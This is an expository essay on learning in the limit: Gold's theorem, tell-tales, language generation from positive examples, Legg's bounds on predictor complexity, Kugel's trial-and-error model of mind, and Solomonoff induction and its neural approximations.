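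To prove it, take a program that satisfies the condition. From some point on the guard exceeds its running time, so the learner never suspends it again and its weight stays at a fixed positive number. Each program that doesn't print the sequence is eventually discarded, suspended forever or penalised without limit, so the total weight of any finite group of them tends to zero. Such a group can include all the incorrect programs up to any chosen length. No program text is the beginning of another, so the numbers 1/2ᴸ, where L is the length of a text, add up to at most 1. Choosing a large enough length therefore makes the total weight of all longer programs as small as we like, and the correct programs' share of the total weight tends to 1.

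### Stronger axioms and faster functions

How much this learner can learn depends on its axioms. Reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms particular theorems require, provides a standard scale of axiom systems. The weakest of the five main systems, RCA₀, proves the totality of exactly the primitive recursive functions. A learner based on it therefore succeeds on any sequence that some program prints within a primitive recursive time limit.

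The Ackermann function grows faster than all of these. Suppose the bits of a sequence take Ackermann time to print, whichever program prints them. The theorem then gives no guarantee for the learner based on RCA₀. Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that this learner fails, but that requires a separate argument, because their theorem gives only a sufficient condition and the guard itself outgrows every primitive recursive function. The system ACA₀ proves exactly the same functions total as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. These include the Ackermann function, so the learner based on ACA₀ succeeds.

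ACA₀ cannot prove that the Goodstein function is defined for every input. The function counts the steps a certain process takes to reach 0. The process starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the process gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it gives 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60, and the number of steps before it reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits. The process always reaches 0, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A learner needs stronger axioms to learn a sequence whose bits take this much time to compute.

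There is no strongest axiom system to settle on. Zimmermann and Cremers's learner always gives a forecast, so the class of sequences on which it succeeds is listable whatever the axioms. It therefore fails on some computable sequence, and even on some member of B.

### Clock ticks in the sequence

According to Zimmermann and Cremers, the difficulty arises because the learner doesn't know how long its environment took to compute the next bit. In Gold's model the terms of a sequence arrive one after another, so a term that took a century to compute looks the same as one that took a second.

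They therefore consider synchronous sequences, their term for those that some program prints using a bounded average number of steps per bit. For every such sequence, n² is a sufficient time limit in the long run. Even RCA₀, a weak axiom system, proves that n² is total, so it is enough to learn all of them.

An arbitrary computable sequence becomes synchronous if we mark the time that passes while a program computes it. *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective* encodes the bit 0 as 10 and the bit 1 as 11, and uses 00 for a tick of the clock with no new bit. The slides for the work give a similar example.

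| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 10 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| Bit of the original sequence | 0 | – | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |

We don't need the axioms to see why this works. For any program p, let p* be the program that runs p one step at a time and prints a pair after each step that encodes either a new bit or a tick. Even if p stops producing bits, p* goes on printing ticks, so p* is total for every p. The programs 0*, 1*, 2* and so on form a computable list of total programs, and plain enumeration learns every sequence they compute. When the learner settles on p*, p computes the original sequence, without the ticks.

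Gold's theorem still holds, because the ticks are not part of the original sequence and no program can recover them from it. Two programs that print the same bits at different speeds give two different sequences with ticks. Adding ticks turns every computable sequence into a member of a listable class, so it also solves the problem for a designer who can count on ticks.

### What the clock assumes about the environment

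Zimmermann and Cremers consider synchrony natural "as long as one not assumes a malicious environment". How natural it is depends on how fast the environment is relative to the clock.

The learner doesn't need to know the environment's speed, as long as that speed is constant. If the environment performs several steps per tick, we can list a version of each p* for every possible number of steps per tick. A head start is also harmless. Even if the environment computed a million bits before the learner began to watch, the program can store those bits in a finite table, and later bits can't come faster than the environment computes them.

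An environment that speeds up is harder to handle. If its number of steps per tick doubles every year, its total steps after n ticks are still bounded by an exponential function, and a learner can allow for this in its time limits. The learner must know in advance a computable family of functions that includes a bound on the growth. If the speed may grow faster than any such family allows, the clock no longer gives a usable bound.

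Irregular delays break the method in a different way. Suppose the environment prints a simple sequence, such as all zeros, but adds an extra tick before the x-th bit exactly when x belongs to K. No program produces this pattern of ticks, so no p* matches the data and enumeration never settles. The bits are easy to learn, and we can repair the learner by using the ticks only as a bound on running time. The number of ticks before the x-th bit serves as the reported time a(x) in Papazov and Flammarion's method, and delays do no harm because they only raise this bound.

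A malicious environment would try to build a sequence on which the learner fails. To do this, it has to run the learner on the data so far, then choose the next terms to make its guess wrong or force it to change. This work takes time, and if the clock keeps running, the learner sees a tick for every step. The environment then has to account for these ticks as part of the data. Its program, ticks included, is also on the learner's list, so the learner eventually settles on it. If the environment can stop the clock while it works, the learner receives the bits with no trace of the time between them, exactly as in Gold's theorem, and the environment can still make it fail. The environment must therefore have no control over the clock.

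## Learning from positive examples only

A 0–1 sequence describes a set of numbers, namely the places where it has a 1. A learner that reads the sequence finds out in turn whether each number is in the set. In 1967 Gold studied a harder case, in which the learner sees only members of the set, in any order. Such a presentation is called a text for the set if every member appears at some point. A number that has not yet appeared may be outside the set or may come later.

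Gold was studying languages, which this theory treats as sets of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. We can number the strings, so we can use sets of numbers instead.

### Gold's theorem for texts

If a class contains every finite set of numbers and at least one infinite set M, then for any learner that succeeds on all the finite sets, we can build a text for M on which the learner fails.

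1. Show a₁ again and again until the learner guesses {a₁}. It must do so eventually, because a₁ repeated forever is a text for {a₁}.
2. Show a₂, then keep repeating a₁ and a₂ until the learner guesses {a₁, a₂}.
3. Add a₃, and continue in the same way.

Each wait ends, since otherwise the learner would fail on a finite set. The complete text contains exactly the members of M, but the learner wrongly guesses a finite set infinitely often, so even behaviourally correct learners fail.

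At every stage, the target may be either the finite set of numbers seen so far or the infinite set M, and no guess is correct for both. A learner that always guesses exactly the numbers it has seen succeeds on every finite set but never guesses M. A learner that switches to "all even numbers" after seeing ten even numbers fails when the target is just those ten.

The proof does not assume that the learner is a program, so no oracle helps here, although a high oracle lets a learner succeed on all computable sequences.

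The regular languages, which machines with finitely many states can recognise, include all finite languages and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify every regular language from texts. The class is listable, and identification by enumeration can learn it if the learner also sees non-members. With texts, enumeration can settle permanently on a language that is too large, because no positive example can rule it out.

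*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes an odd exception that Gold found. If a primitive recursive program generates the text, one learner succeeds on every set that a program can list. Such texts belong to a listable class of sequences, so the learner can find a program for the text by enumeration, and that program lists the set.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin used tell-tales to characterise the classes that are learnable from texts. A tell-tale for a set L in a class is a finite subset T of L such that no proper subset of L in the class contains T. Once all of T has appeared in the text, the guess L can't be an overestimate.

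Every set in a learnable class has a tell-tale. If a learner succeeds on L, it has a locking sequence for L, a finite string of members after which no further members change its guess. Suppose a strictly smaller set in the class contained all the numbers in that string. If we showed the learner the string and then the rest of the smaller set, it would stay with L and fail to learn the smaller set. The numbers in a locking sequence therefore form a tell-tale.

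Conversely, suppose we can list the sets as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, test membership in each, and compute a tell-tale for each. The learner guesses the first set that contains all the data and whose tell-tale has already appeared. Let L_z be the first set on the list that equals the target. An earlier set that lacks some member of the target drops out when that member appears. An earlier set that is strictly larger than the target never qualifies, because its tell-tale can't lie inside the target. Eventually the learner guesses L_z and keeps it.

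If we ignore computability, as *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) does, a countable class can be learned from positive examples whenever each language in it has a tell-tale. If the learner must be a program, it also needs a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) distinguishes these two versions of the condition.

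For example, let P_a be the set of all integers from a upwards, for any integer a. The class of all these sets meets the condition. The number a is a tell-tale for P_a, because any P_b that contains a also contains all of P_a. The learner guesses P_a, where a is the smallest number seen so far.

If we add the set Z of all integers, the class fails the condition. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member a and lies inside P_a, which is a proper subset of Z. So Z has no tell-tale, and no learner succeeds on the larger class.

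### Does the theorem show that language is innate?

Children hear many sentences of their language but are commonly thought to get little information about which strings of words are not sentences. Some writers have therefore read Gold's theorem as a proof that children are born with knowledge of language. They argue that an unrestricted class of candidate languages cannot be learned from sentences alone, and since children do learn, something innate must restrict the candidates.

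Johnson points out that "learn" changes meaning during the argument. Gold's learner has to find exactly the right language from every possible text, with no time limit. A child learns approximately the right language from ordinary speech within a few years, after hearing perhaps 4.28 million sentences by one estimate.

Neither learning in Gold's sense nor learning as children do it implies the other. If Gold's learner had to finish within a fixed number of sentences, it couldn't always tell apart even two languages that share that many sentences. The texts that defeat learners in Gold's proof repeat a few sentences until the learner commits to a guess, and no child grows up with speech like that. So children's success doesn't show that human languages are learnable in Gold's sense, and we can't infer from the theorem that the candidate languages are restricted. Even if they were, the theorem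 wouldn't settle whether the restriction was innate.

The theorem covers every possible learner, including those that treat the absence of a type of sentence as evidence against it and those that prefer simpler or more general rules. The popular objections that children learn in these ways therefore fail. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class overlap, not from the complexity of their grammars. Even an infinite class of very complex languages is trivially learnable if no two of them share a sentence, since the first sentence identifies the language.

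### Producing new members

Motivated by large language models, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proposed an easier task in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A generator sees a text for an unknown infinite set from a given class. After each term it outputs a number, without ever being told whether its outputs are right. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a member of the set that has not yet appeared in the text.

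For the class containing Z and every set P_a, the generator can output the largest number seen plus 1. This output is correct from the first term on, although no learner can identify every set in the class.

Plain enumeration doesn't work in general, because a generator that gets stuck on a set that is too large may output non-members forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method looks for smaller sets but doesn't need to find the right one. List the sets in the class as L₁, L₂, L₃, …. After t terms, the generator considers only the first t sets. A set is critical if it contains all the data and is a subset of every earlier set that also contains all the data. The generator takes the last critical set and outputs its smallest member that has not appeared in the data.

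Suppose the class consists of five sets:

- L₁: all positive integers
- L₂: the even numbers
- L₃: the multiples of 3
- L₄: the multiples of 4
- L₅: the multiples of 4 except 16

The target is L₄.

| Step | New term | Sets considered that contain the data | Last critical set | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 2 (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | L₁, L₂, L₃ | L₂ | 2 (wrong) |
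| 4 | 4 | L₁, L₂, L₄ | L₄ | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | L₁, L₂, L₄, L₅ | L₅ | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | L₁, L₂, L₄ | L₄ | 20 |

At step 3, L₃ is not critical because it contains odd numbers and L₂ does not. At step 5, the generator uses the wrong set, but the output is still correct because L₅ is a subset of the target.

The method works for every countable class of infinite sets. Let the target be L_z. Only finitely many sets come before L_z on the list, and each one that lacks some member of L_z drops out when that member appears. Once all such sets have dropped out, every earlier set that still contains the data also contains all of L_z, so L_z is critical and stays critical. Any critical set later on the list lies inside L_z by definition. The last critical set is therefore L_z or a subset of it, so any member of it that has not yet appeared is a correct output.

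Checking whether one infinite set lies inside another may take infinitely many comparisons, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program compares the sets only on the numbers up to some m and raises m until it finds an output. As m rises, the last set that looks critical may turn out not to be, and the program then moves to an earlier one. This can happen at most t − 1 times at step t, so the search ends. The target stays critical, so the outputs are still correct in the long run.

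The program only needs a way to decide, for any i and x, whether x belongs to Lᵢ. A computable list of total programs provides this, so a class has a computable generator whenever such a list includes a program for every set in the class and every program on the list decides an infinite set.

### How many examples a generator needs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may take arbitrarily long to become correct if the text comes in an unhelpful order. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) introduced two stronger requirements. In uniform generation, the same number of distinct examples must be enough for every set in the class and every order. In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on the set but not on the order.

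Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that every finite class allows uniform generation. Let m be the largest finite number of members shared by any group of sets in the class. After m + 1 distinct examples, the sets that contain all the data must share infinitely many members, any of which is a safe output. No fixed number of examples is always enough for identification, even with only two sets. If the candidates are the set of all numbers and the set of even numbers, any number of even examples fits both.

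Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that every countable class allows non-uniform generation. Their generator goes through the first t sets that contain the data and keeps a running intersection, adding a set only if the result is still infinite.

This requires knowing which intersections are infinite, which membership tests can't determine. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no program limited to such tests can achieve non-uniform generation for every class, even when each class contains only two sets. The proof builds the two sets while the program runs. The examples belong to both sets, but any other number that the program tests or outputs goes into just one of them. After any number of examples, the latest output therefore lies outside one of the sets, which we can choose as the target.

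For context-free languages, which are generated by simple rewriting rules, *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that a computable bound on the number of examples a generator needs would decide the halting problem. A standard construction shows why. For any Turing machine, there are two context-free languages whose only common strings are the correct records of the machine's first steps, one record for each number of steps. If the machine halts, a generator that has seen all these records has no output that is safe for both languages, so it needs more examples. For the five-state busy beaver, the generator needs more than 47 million.

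### Validity and breadth

The generator above may produce members from an ever thinner part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors with the false statements of language models, and its later narrowness with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of what it should cover. They asked whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that it is, using a requirement they call exhaustive generation. If we stopped the text at any time after some point and let the generator run forever, it would have to produce every member that had not appeared as an example or an output, with only finitely many errors.

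The class consisting of Z and the sets P_a shows why this can fail. While the text contains only numbers from 0 upwards, the target may be P₀, so the generator must eventually reach a state in which it would produce only finitely many negative numbers. We then show it −1 and continue with a text for P₋₁ until it reaches such a state again, and so on downwards. The result is a text for Z on which, infinitely often, the generator would miss all but finitely many negative numbers.

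Exhaustive generation is still easier than identification. One example is the class that contains Z and, for each integer, the set of all other integers. Z has no tell-tale, so no learner identifies every set in this class, but a generator that lists all integers makes at most one error for any set in the class.

The difference between generation and identification largely disappears if the generator must cover the whole set without making any errors. A program that outputs the examples so far and then the generator's further outputs is then a correct program for the set, so the generator gives us a behaviourally correct learner. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this task is as hard as identification for a large class of generators.

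According to a table in *Flood and Harvest* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved in 2025 that a generator for any countable class can achieve a weaker form of breadth, covering a positive proportion of the target.

### Classes too large to list, and generators that are programs

Generation may be impossible for uncountable classes. No generator succeeds on the class of all infinite sets of numbers, because we can show it new numbers one at a time and exclude from the set each new number it outputs. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, found two classes that each have a generator although their union has none. The same happens with learners for sequences.

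Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, found the exact condition for generation in the limit and checked the proof in Lean. It must be possible to give each set L a finite subset W(L), its witness, so that for any finite data, the sets that contain the data and whose witnesses appear in it have infinitely many members in common. Unlike a tell-tale, which rules out smaller sets, a witness only has to guarantee a common supply of outputs.

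This condition ignores computability. Even a class containing only one set may have no computable generator, meaning one that is a program. Li and colleagues prove that an infinite set has a computable generator exactly when some procedure can list infinitely many of its members and nothing else. Such a list supplies the generator's outputs. Conversely, they convert any successful computable generator into one that is always correct once it has seen a certain finite set of members. Feeding it those members and then its own outputs produces the list. No procedure can list infinitely many of the numbers outside Post's simple set and nothing else, so those numbers have no computable generator, although a generator that is not a program could output the smallest one not yet seen.

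A class may also lack a single generator that works for all its sets, even when each set has its own. A set has density one if the proportion of the numbers below n that it contains tends to 1 as n grows. Every decidable set of density one has a computable generator, which outputs the smallest member not yet seen. Li and colleagues show that no single program works for all of these sets. At stage r, we show the program all the numbers up to 2ʳ that we have not excluded. If it then outputs a number it has not been shown, we exclude that number. Each stage excludes at most one more number, which is above 2ʳ, so the resulting set is decidable and has density one. But at every stage the program outputs either a number it has already seen or one outside the set.

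These sets are not listable either. For any computable list of 0–1 sequences, take all the numbers except those powers 2ᵉ at which row e has a 1. This set is decidable, has density one, and differs from each row e at 2ᵉ.

A class can thus have a list and a generator and still not be learnable from texts. B, the class of time-bounded halting sequences, has a learner even though no procedure lists it.

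| Class | Listable? | Learnable from the full 0–1 sequence? | Learnable from members only? | Computable generator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sets P_a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All sets P_a, and Z | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decidable sets of density one | No | No | No | No |

The density-one sets are unlearnable even from the full sequence because we can place any computable 0–1 sequence at the powers of 2 and put 1s everywhere else.

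Viewed as a set, each member of B contains the programs that stop within a certain time limit when run on their own number. Generation is trivial because infinitely many programs stop at their first step, and every limit allows at least one step. The generator can output these programs one after another without learning anything about the limit.

Identification from members alone is impossible. Take a limit t that grows without bound, and let T be any finite part of the set that t produces. Let c be the value of t at the largest number in T. If we stop the limit program after c steps whenever it would run longer, we get a new limit that still never decreases. Its set contains T and lies inside the original set, but it lacks programs that t allows and that stop at step c + 1. Since T was arbitrary, the original set has no tell-tale. Under the lower limit, the full sequence would have a 0 at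 one of those programs. A text contains no 0s, so the learner never gets this evidence.

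## Judging what the theorems imply for building intelligent systems

Several writers have drawn conclusions about artificial intelligence from theorems like these. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg concluded that beyond some point people can find more powerful prediction programs only by experiment. The computer scientist Peter Kugel argued that a machine limited to ordinary computation can't be intelligent. Others treat Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction as an ideal that real systems should approximate. The theorems are correct, but each of these claims also depends on assumptions that the theorems don't prove.

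### Predictors for all simple sequences

No predictor that always answers succeeds on every computable 0–1 sequence, so Legg considers only sequences of limited complexity. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Let Cₙ be the set of sequences of complexity at most n, and let Pₙ be the set of predictors that always answer and make only finitely many errors on each sequence in Cₙ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so Cₙ is finite and therefore listable, which means Pₙ is never empty. Legg asks how long the predictors in Pₙ have to be.

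For an upper bound, let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, which always happens because h programs never stop printing. It then outputs bit k + 1 of one whose first k bits match the data. All but h of the programs print only finitely many bits, so once k is large enough, the h programs that print k + 1 bits are exactly the ones that print forever. One of them prints the target, and any that print something else eventually disagree with the data.

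As with the finite halting tables, a single count replaces the separate facts about each program. The count fits in n + 1 bits, and marking where it ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more. Some member of Pₙ therefore has complexity below n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c, where c is the same for every n. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 1,021 bits plus c.

No member of Pₙ can be much shorter. For any predictor p, consider the sequence that always does the opposite of what p forecasts. A program for this sequence needs only p and a fixed number d of extra bits. If p is in Pₙ, the sequence lies outside Cₙ because p is wrong about every term, so the sequence has complexity more than n. Therefore p has complexity more than n − d.

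No program can turn every n into a member of Pₙ, even though every Pₙ has members. The program and n together would describe the output, and n takes only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to write down. Since the program's length is fixed, the whole description would be far shorter than n − d bits for large n.

The lower bound applies to predictors that succeed on every sequence in Cₙ. A short predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, the one that always forecasts 0 succeeds on any sequence that ends in zeros. But Legg also shows that every short predictor fails on some individual sequences. If we know how many predictors are shorter than n bits, we can run all programs shorter than n bits until that many have output a prediction for every string up to the current length, then follow the program with the fewest errors so far. Legg's sequence always does the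 opposite of this forecast. At each step a program with the fewest errors makes another, so every predictor shorter than n bits makes infinitely many errors. The sequence's complexity is at most n plus a term that grows like log₂ n.

### What a formal system cannot prove

Legg then applies the lower bound to proofs. If an axiom system can express the statement "p is in Pₙ", then for a given n, a program can search the system's proofs until it finds one of such a statement, then output that p.

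Suppose, for illustration, that this search program takes 800 bits, not counting n, and that d is 200. Writing down n = 1,018 takes fewer than 18 bits, so any p that the search finds has complexity below 818. But every member of Pₙ has complexity above 1,018 − 200 = 818. The search therefore never finds a proof for n = 1,018, or for any larger n. Predictors in Pₙ exist, but the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is in Pₙ.

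Legg states the theorem for every consistent system, but the proof also requires that whatever the system proves about membership in Pₙ is true. Otherwise the search might output a program that isn't in Pₙ, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, but doesn't calculate it.

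### Whether only experiments can find powerful predictors

Legg concludes from these results that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He means this to apply also to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

However, we can build a predictor even if we cannot prove that it works. As with the halting tables, for any n we can write down one version of Legg's predictor for each possible count h, and one of these versions is in Pₙ. We may not be able to prove which version is correct, but somebody could still have the correct one and use it.

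Finding it is harder because of its length. An automatic search that receives only n, whether it looks for proofs, runs tests or imitates evolution, can't output anything much more complex than the search program itself. For large enough n, it therefore never finds a member of Pₙ. Trial and error can't find h from n either. With answers about the halting set K, we can detect the programs that stop printing one by one, and we know we have found them all when h programs remain. So if trial and error could find h, answers about K would be enough to decide which programs print forever. But that question is as hard as totality, which K is not enough to decide.

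So the lower bound limits experimenters as much as mathematicians. An experiment can get past it only by using outside information, such as training data. If the search program has S bits and the data have D bits, the result has complexity at most about S + D, and n can't be much larger than that. Having plenty of data isn't enough, though, since the results of a billion coin tosses are very complex but contain no information about h.

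Another of Legg's results shows that this matters little to somebody building a predictor. One short program learns every sequence for which some program, for all large n, prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first that fits the data. Any faster-growing computable limit would also work. So the sequences that need long predictors are, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute".

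For the remaining sequences, mathematicians have already found a short general predictor and proved that it works, but it is slow. After 30 bits it needs about 2⁶² steps, or about 146 years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Engineers want a predictor that learns quickly from limited data, and the theorems about Pₙ don't cover that. Legg acknowledges the gap and suggests limiting the resources of both the predictor and the source of the sequence, which makes the analysis much harder.

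### Whether intelligence needs trial and error

Kugel starts from the observation that trial and error can solve the halting problem in the limit, while ordinary computation can't solve it. *Early Hypercomputers*, a chapter about machines more powerful than Turing's, describes the four-part model of the mind that Kugel built on this observation.

| Part | Example of its task | Procedure it needs, according to Kugel |
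|---|---|---|
| Input processor | Recognising a tiger | One that never stops, like checking that a program runs forever |
| Central processor | Finding an input that makes a program give a desired output | Trial and error with a fixed limit on mind changes |
| Output processor | Holding the theory that all swans are white until a black one turns up | Trial and error |
| Program selector | Choosing a program for the situation | A filter that passes only total programs |

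The chapter leaves open how many mind changes the central processor needs. For the task in the table, one is enough. The processor starts with the answer "no such input", searches for one, and changes its answer if it finds one.

A learner in Gold's sense is a program that computes each of its guesses from finite data in the ordinary way, although there may be no program that computes the final answer as a function of the input. Similarly, a scientist who replaces one theory with another could be carrying out an ordinary computation at every step, so the swan example doesn't show that forming theories goes beyond computation.

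In *You Don't Need a Hypercomputer to Evaluate an Uncomputable Function*, Kugel argues that existing computers can already evaluate uncomputable functions if we let them do more than compute. This changes how we use a computer and needs no new hardware. *Early Hypercomputers* describes an example by Jaakko Hintikka and Arto Mutanen, a Turing machine that records its results on a separate tape. The machine can solve problems in the limit if it is allowed to erase results, but is otherwise equivalent to an ordinary Turing machine.

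A learner can succeed on B, the class of time-bounded halting sequences, because it is allowed to revise its guesses. But much of this advantage disappears when the system has to act on those guesses. Suppose we use the learner for B to make forecasts by running its current guess for up to a million steps and forecasting 0 if it hasn't finished. This predictor always answers, so by Bārzdiņš's theorem it succeeds only on a listable class. B is not listable, so the predictor makes infinitely many errors on some member of B. The same holds for any other computable time limit, so the problem also affects a robot or a trading program that must respond by a deadline.

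Trial and error cannot decide which programs are total, so a mind whose program selector could do so would be more than a trial-and-error machine. The learner for B shows that a good program can be chosen without this ability.

Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin criticised Kugel on different grounds in a letter to Communications of the ACM. They agreed that Turing machines are too narrow a model, but objected that learning in the limit is passive. An agent that learns from rewards has to explore its environment, and they expected interaction to be a more useful extension of computing. Exploration can speed up learning, for example when the agent can request the one term that separates two candidates. But it doesn't remove the limits on prediction, because in some environments the agent's actions have no effect and it can only predict.

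### Solomonoff's method as an ideal

Solomonoff's method gives every program of L bits a weight of 1/2ᴸ, which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the programs that reproduce the data and continue with 0 to the total weight of those that reproduce the data and continue with 1.

Suppose only three programs reproduce the data so far. A 10-bit program with weight 8/8,192 and a 13-bit program with weight 1/8,192 continue with 0, while a 12-bit program with weight 2/8,192 continues with 1. The method gives 0 a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. In reality, infinitely many programs contribute. As with weighted voting over a list, each wrong forecast removes at least half of the remaining weight, so if an N-bit program prints the sequence, the method makes at most about N wrong forecasts.

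Unlike voting over a list, the method includes programs that may stop printing, and no computable process can screen them out. We can still approximate the total weight behind any string of bits from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints the string. But a forecast is the ratio of two such totals, and since both can keep rising, the ratio can move up and down.

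No program can approximate the forecasts from below, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first showed in 2015. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence that starts with 1s until the approximation gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen because the sequence of all 1s is computable and the method learns it. A 0 follows, then more 1s until the approximation again exceeds one half, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the forecasts are wrong at infinitely many places, which contradicts the method's success on all computable sequences.

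A program can approximate the forecasts only in Putnam's trial and error sense. Its values converge to the right probability, but we can never tell how close they are. To use a forecast, we have to stop the approximation at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's diagonal argument gives a computable sequence on which it fails.

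Solomonoff proposed that the method could still be a "gold standard", an unattainable ideal that we approach by allowing more programs and more time. Sterkenburg accepts that doing so brings us closer to the ideal in a clear sense, but doubts that this is useful guidance, for several reasons.

The method depends on the choice of a universal machine, which runs the programs. Two versions of the method can assign a given sequence probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. We can also choose the universal machine so that any predictor, however poor, counts as an approximation to the ideal. We therefore need reasons from outside the theory to prefer one approximation to another. Every approximation also fails on some computable sequences, whereas the ideal was attractive because it succeeds on all of them.

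The ideal method succeeds on every computable sequence because it gives every candidate some weight. Giving short programs more weight affects how soon it succeeds but doesn't guarantee success. Defenders may still see this preference as support for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg replies that we can obtain the same family of predictors without starting from coin tosses and program lengths.

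I find this criticism convincing as far as advice to engineers goes.

The limit of about N errors is still a useful benchmark for how little data a learner would need if computing time were unlimited.

### Training networks to approximate it

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs to try to get closer to the ideal. In theory, a network that learned to predict these outputs perfectly would make Solomonoff's forecasts. But there are infinitely many programs, and some run forever or produce endless output, so the team ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Each network trained for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

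Larger networks predicted better. The networks never saw the programs that generated the sequences, but all of them beat a benchmark computed from those programs. The benchmark is loose because it counts the weight of a single program, while Solomonoff's method adds up the weights of all programs with the same output. Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better on a separate set of 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In another experiment, with sources whose next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, the largest transformers (the type of network behind most language models) matched the best possible predictor, but they failed on sequences four times as long as those in training.

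Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. Bārzdiņš's theorem implies that the networks cannot share it, because a trained network always gives a forecast. The limits on steps and output length also make the set of possible training sequences finite, so a designer with enough time could write an exact predictor for it. The experiment tested whether training finds a fast approximation to that predictor, a practical question that the theorems do not answer.

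Work since then has looked for a similar preference for simplicity in ordinary networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who set the parameters of networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating it as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. The result shows that these networks favour one kind of simplicity, and we still have to find out which data suit that preference.

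### What the data supply

The most direct argument from these theorems to machine learning is that data supply information that a designer lacks. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on an online forum, criticizes computability theory for treating input as an afterthought, although real computers can take in large amounts of richly structured data and adapt to them. B seems to be a good example, since the late stops in each member reveal a bound on its time limit that a designer doesn't have.

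But the learner for B is itself a designed program. Stephan and Zeugmann wrote it and proved that it works before any data arrived. The theorem compares a designer's list of finished programs with a designer's procedure that uses data to choose among unfinished ones. It shows that the procedure can cover more, which supports designing learners and does not count against design itself.

The comparison is also uneven, because only the learner sees the data. Something in the environment has already run the program that sets the time limit, and the bits carry some information from that run. A designer who received the same bits could run the learner. The data help by showing which member of B is the target. They contain nothing uncomputable, since every member of B has a program.

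A comment on *Paradigms for computation* compares the world to an oracle that real computers consult. The theorems limit this comparison, because only a high oracle lets a learner succeed on all computable sequences, and no computable oracle is high. If some program could generate everything that a computer ever observes, the world can't be a high oracle. If the world isn't computable, it might be one, but that is a claim about physics that needs its own evidence.

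The data also have to contain the right kind of information, such as running times or late stops. A large amount of data is not enough, since in Gold's theorem the learner eventually sees every term of the sequence and still fails. A small change can remove the needed information. If we let the limits for B rise and fall, the learner receives just as many bits but can no longer succeed.

Even when the data contain what the learner needs, the learner has no way to detect when its guess is final. In B, every finite beginning belongs to many different members, so if we stop the learner after any fixed number of terms, its guess is wrong for some members with that beginning. This matters for a system that people train for a while and then freeze, because the theorem guarantees success only for a learner that can keep revising its guess, and it puts no limit on how long success takes.

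Over a fixed period, however, the difference between learning and listing disappears. If a system will make only a million forecasts, there are finitely many sequences of that length, and a program can list them all. The list would be far too long to use, but whether a class is listable doesn't depend on the time or memory needed to list it.

### Certifying a learned program

Above the threshold, Legg's theorem rules out proving that any predictor belongs to Pₙ, no matter how it was found, so training a predictor first and certifying it afterwards won't work. Testing can't replace the proof, because membership in Pₙ depends on infinitely many future forecasts.

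The same problem arises for B. If an axiom system proves no false statements and a program can list its theorems, then the programs that the system proves total form a computable list, as with ZF. That list misses some member of B. The learner settles on a correct program for that member, but the system can't prove that any correct program for it is total.

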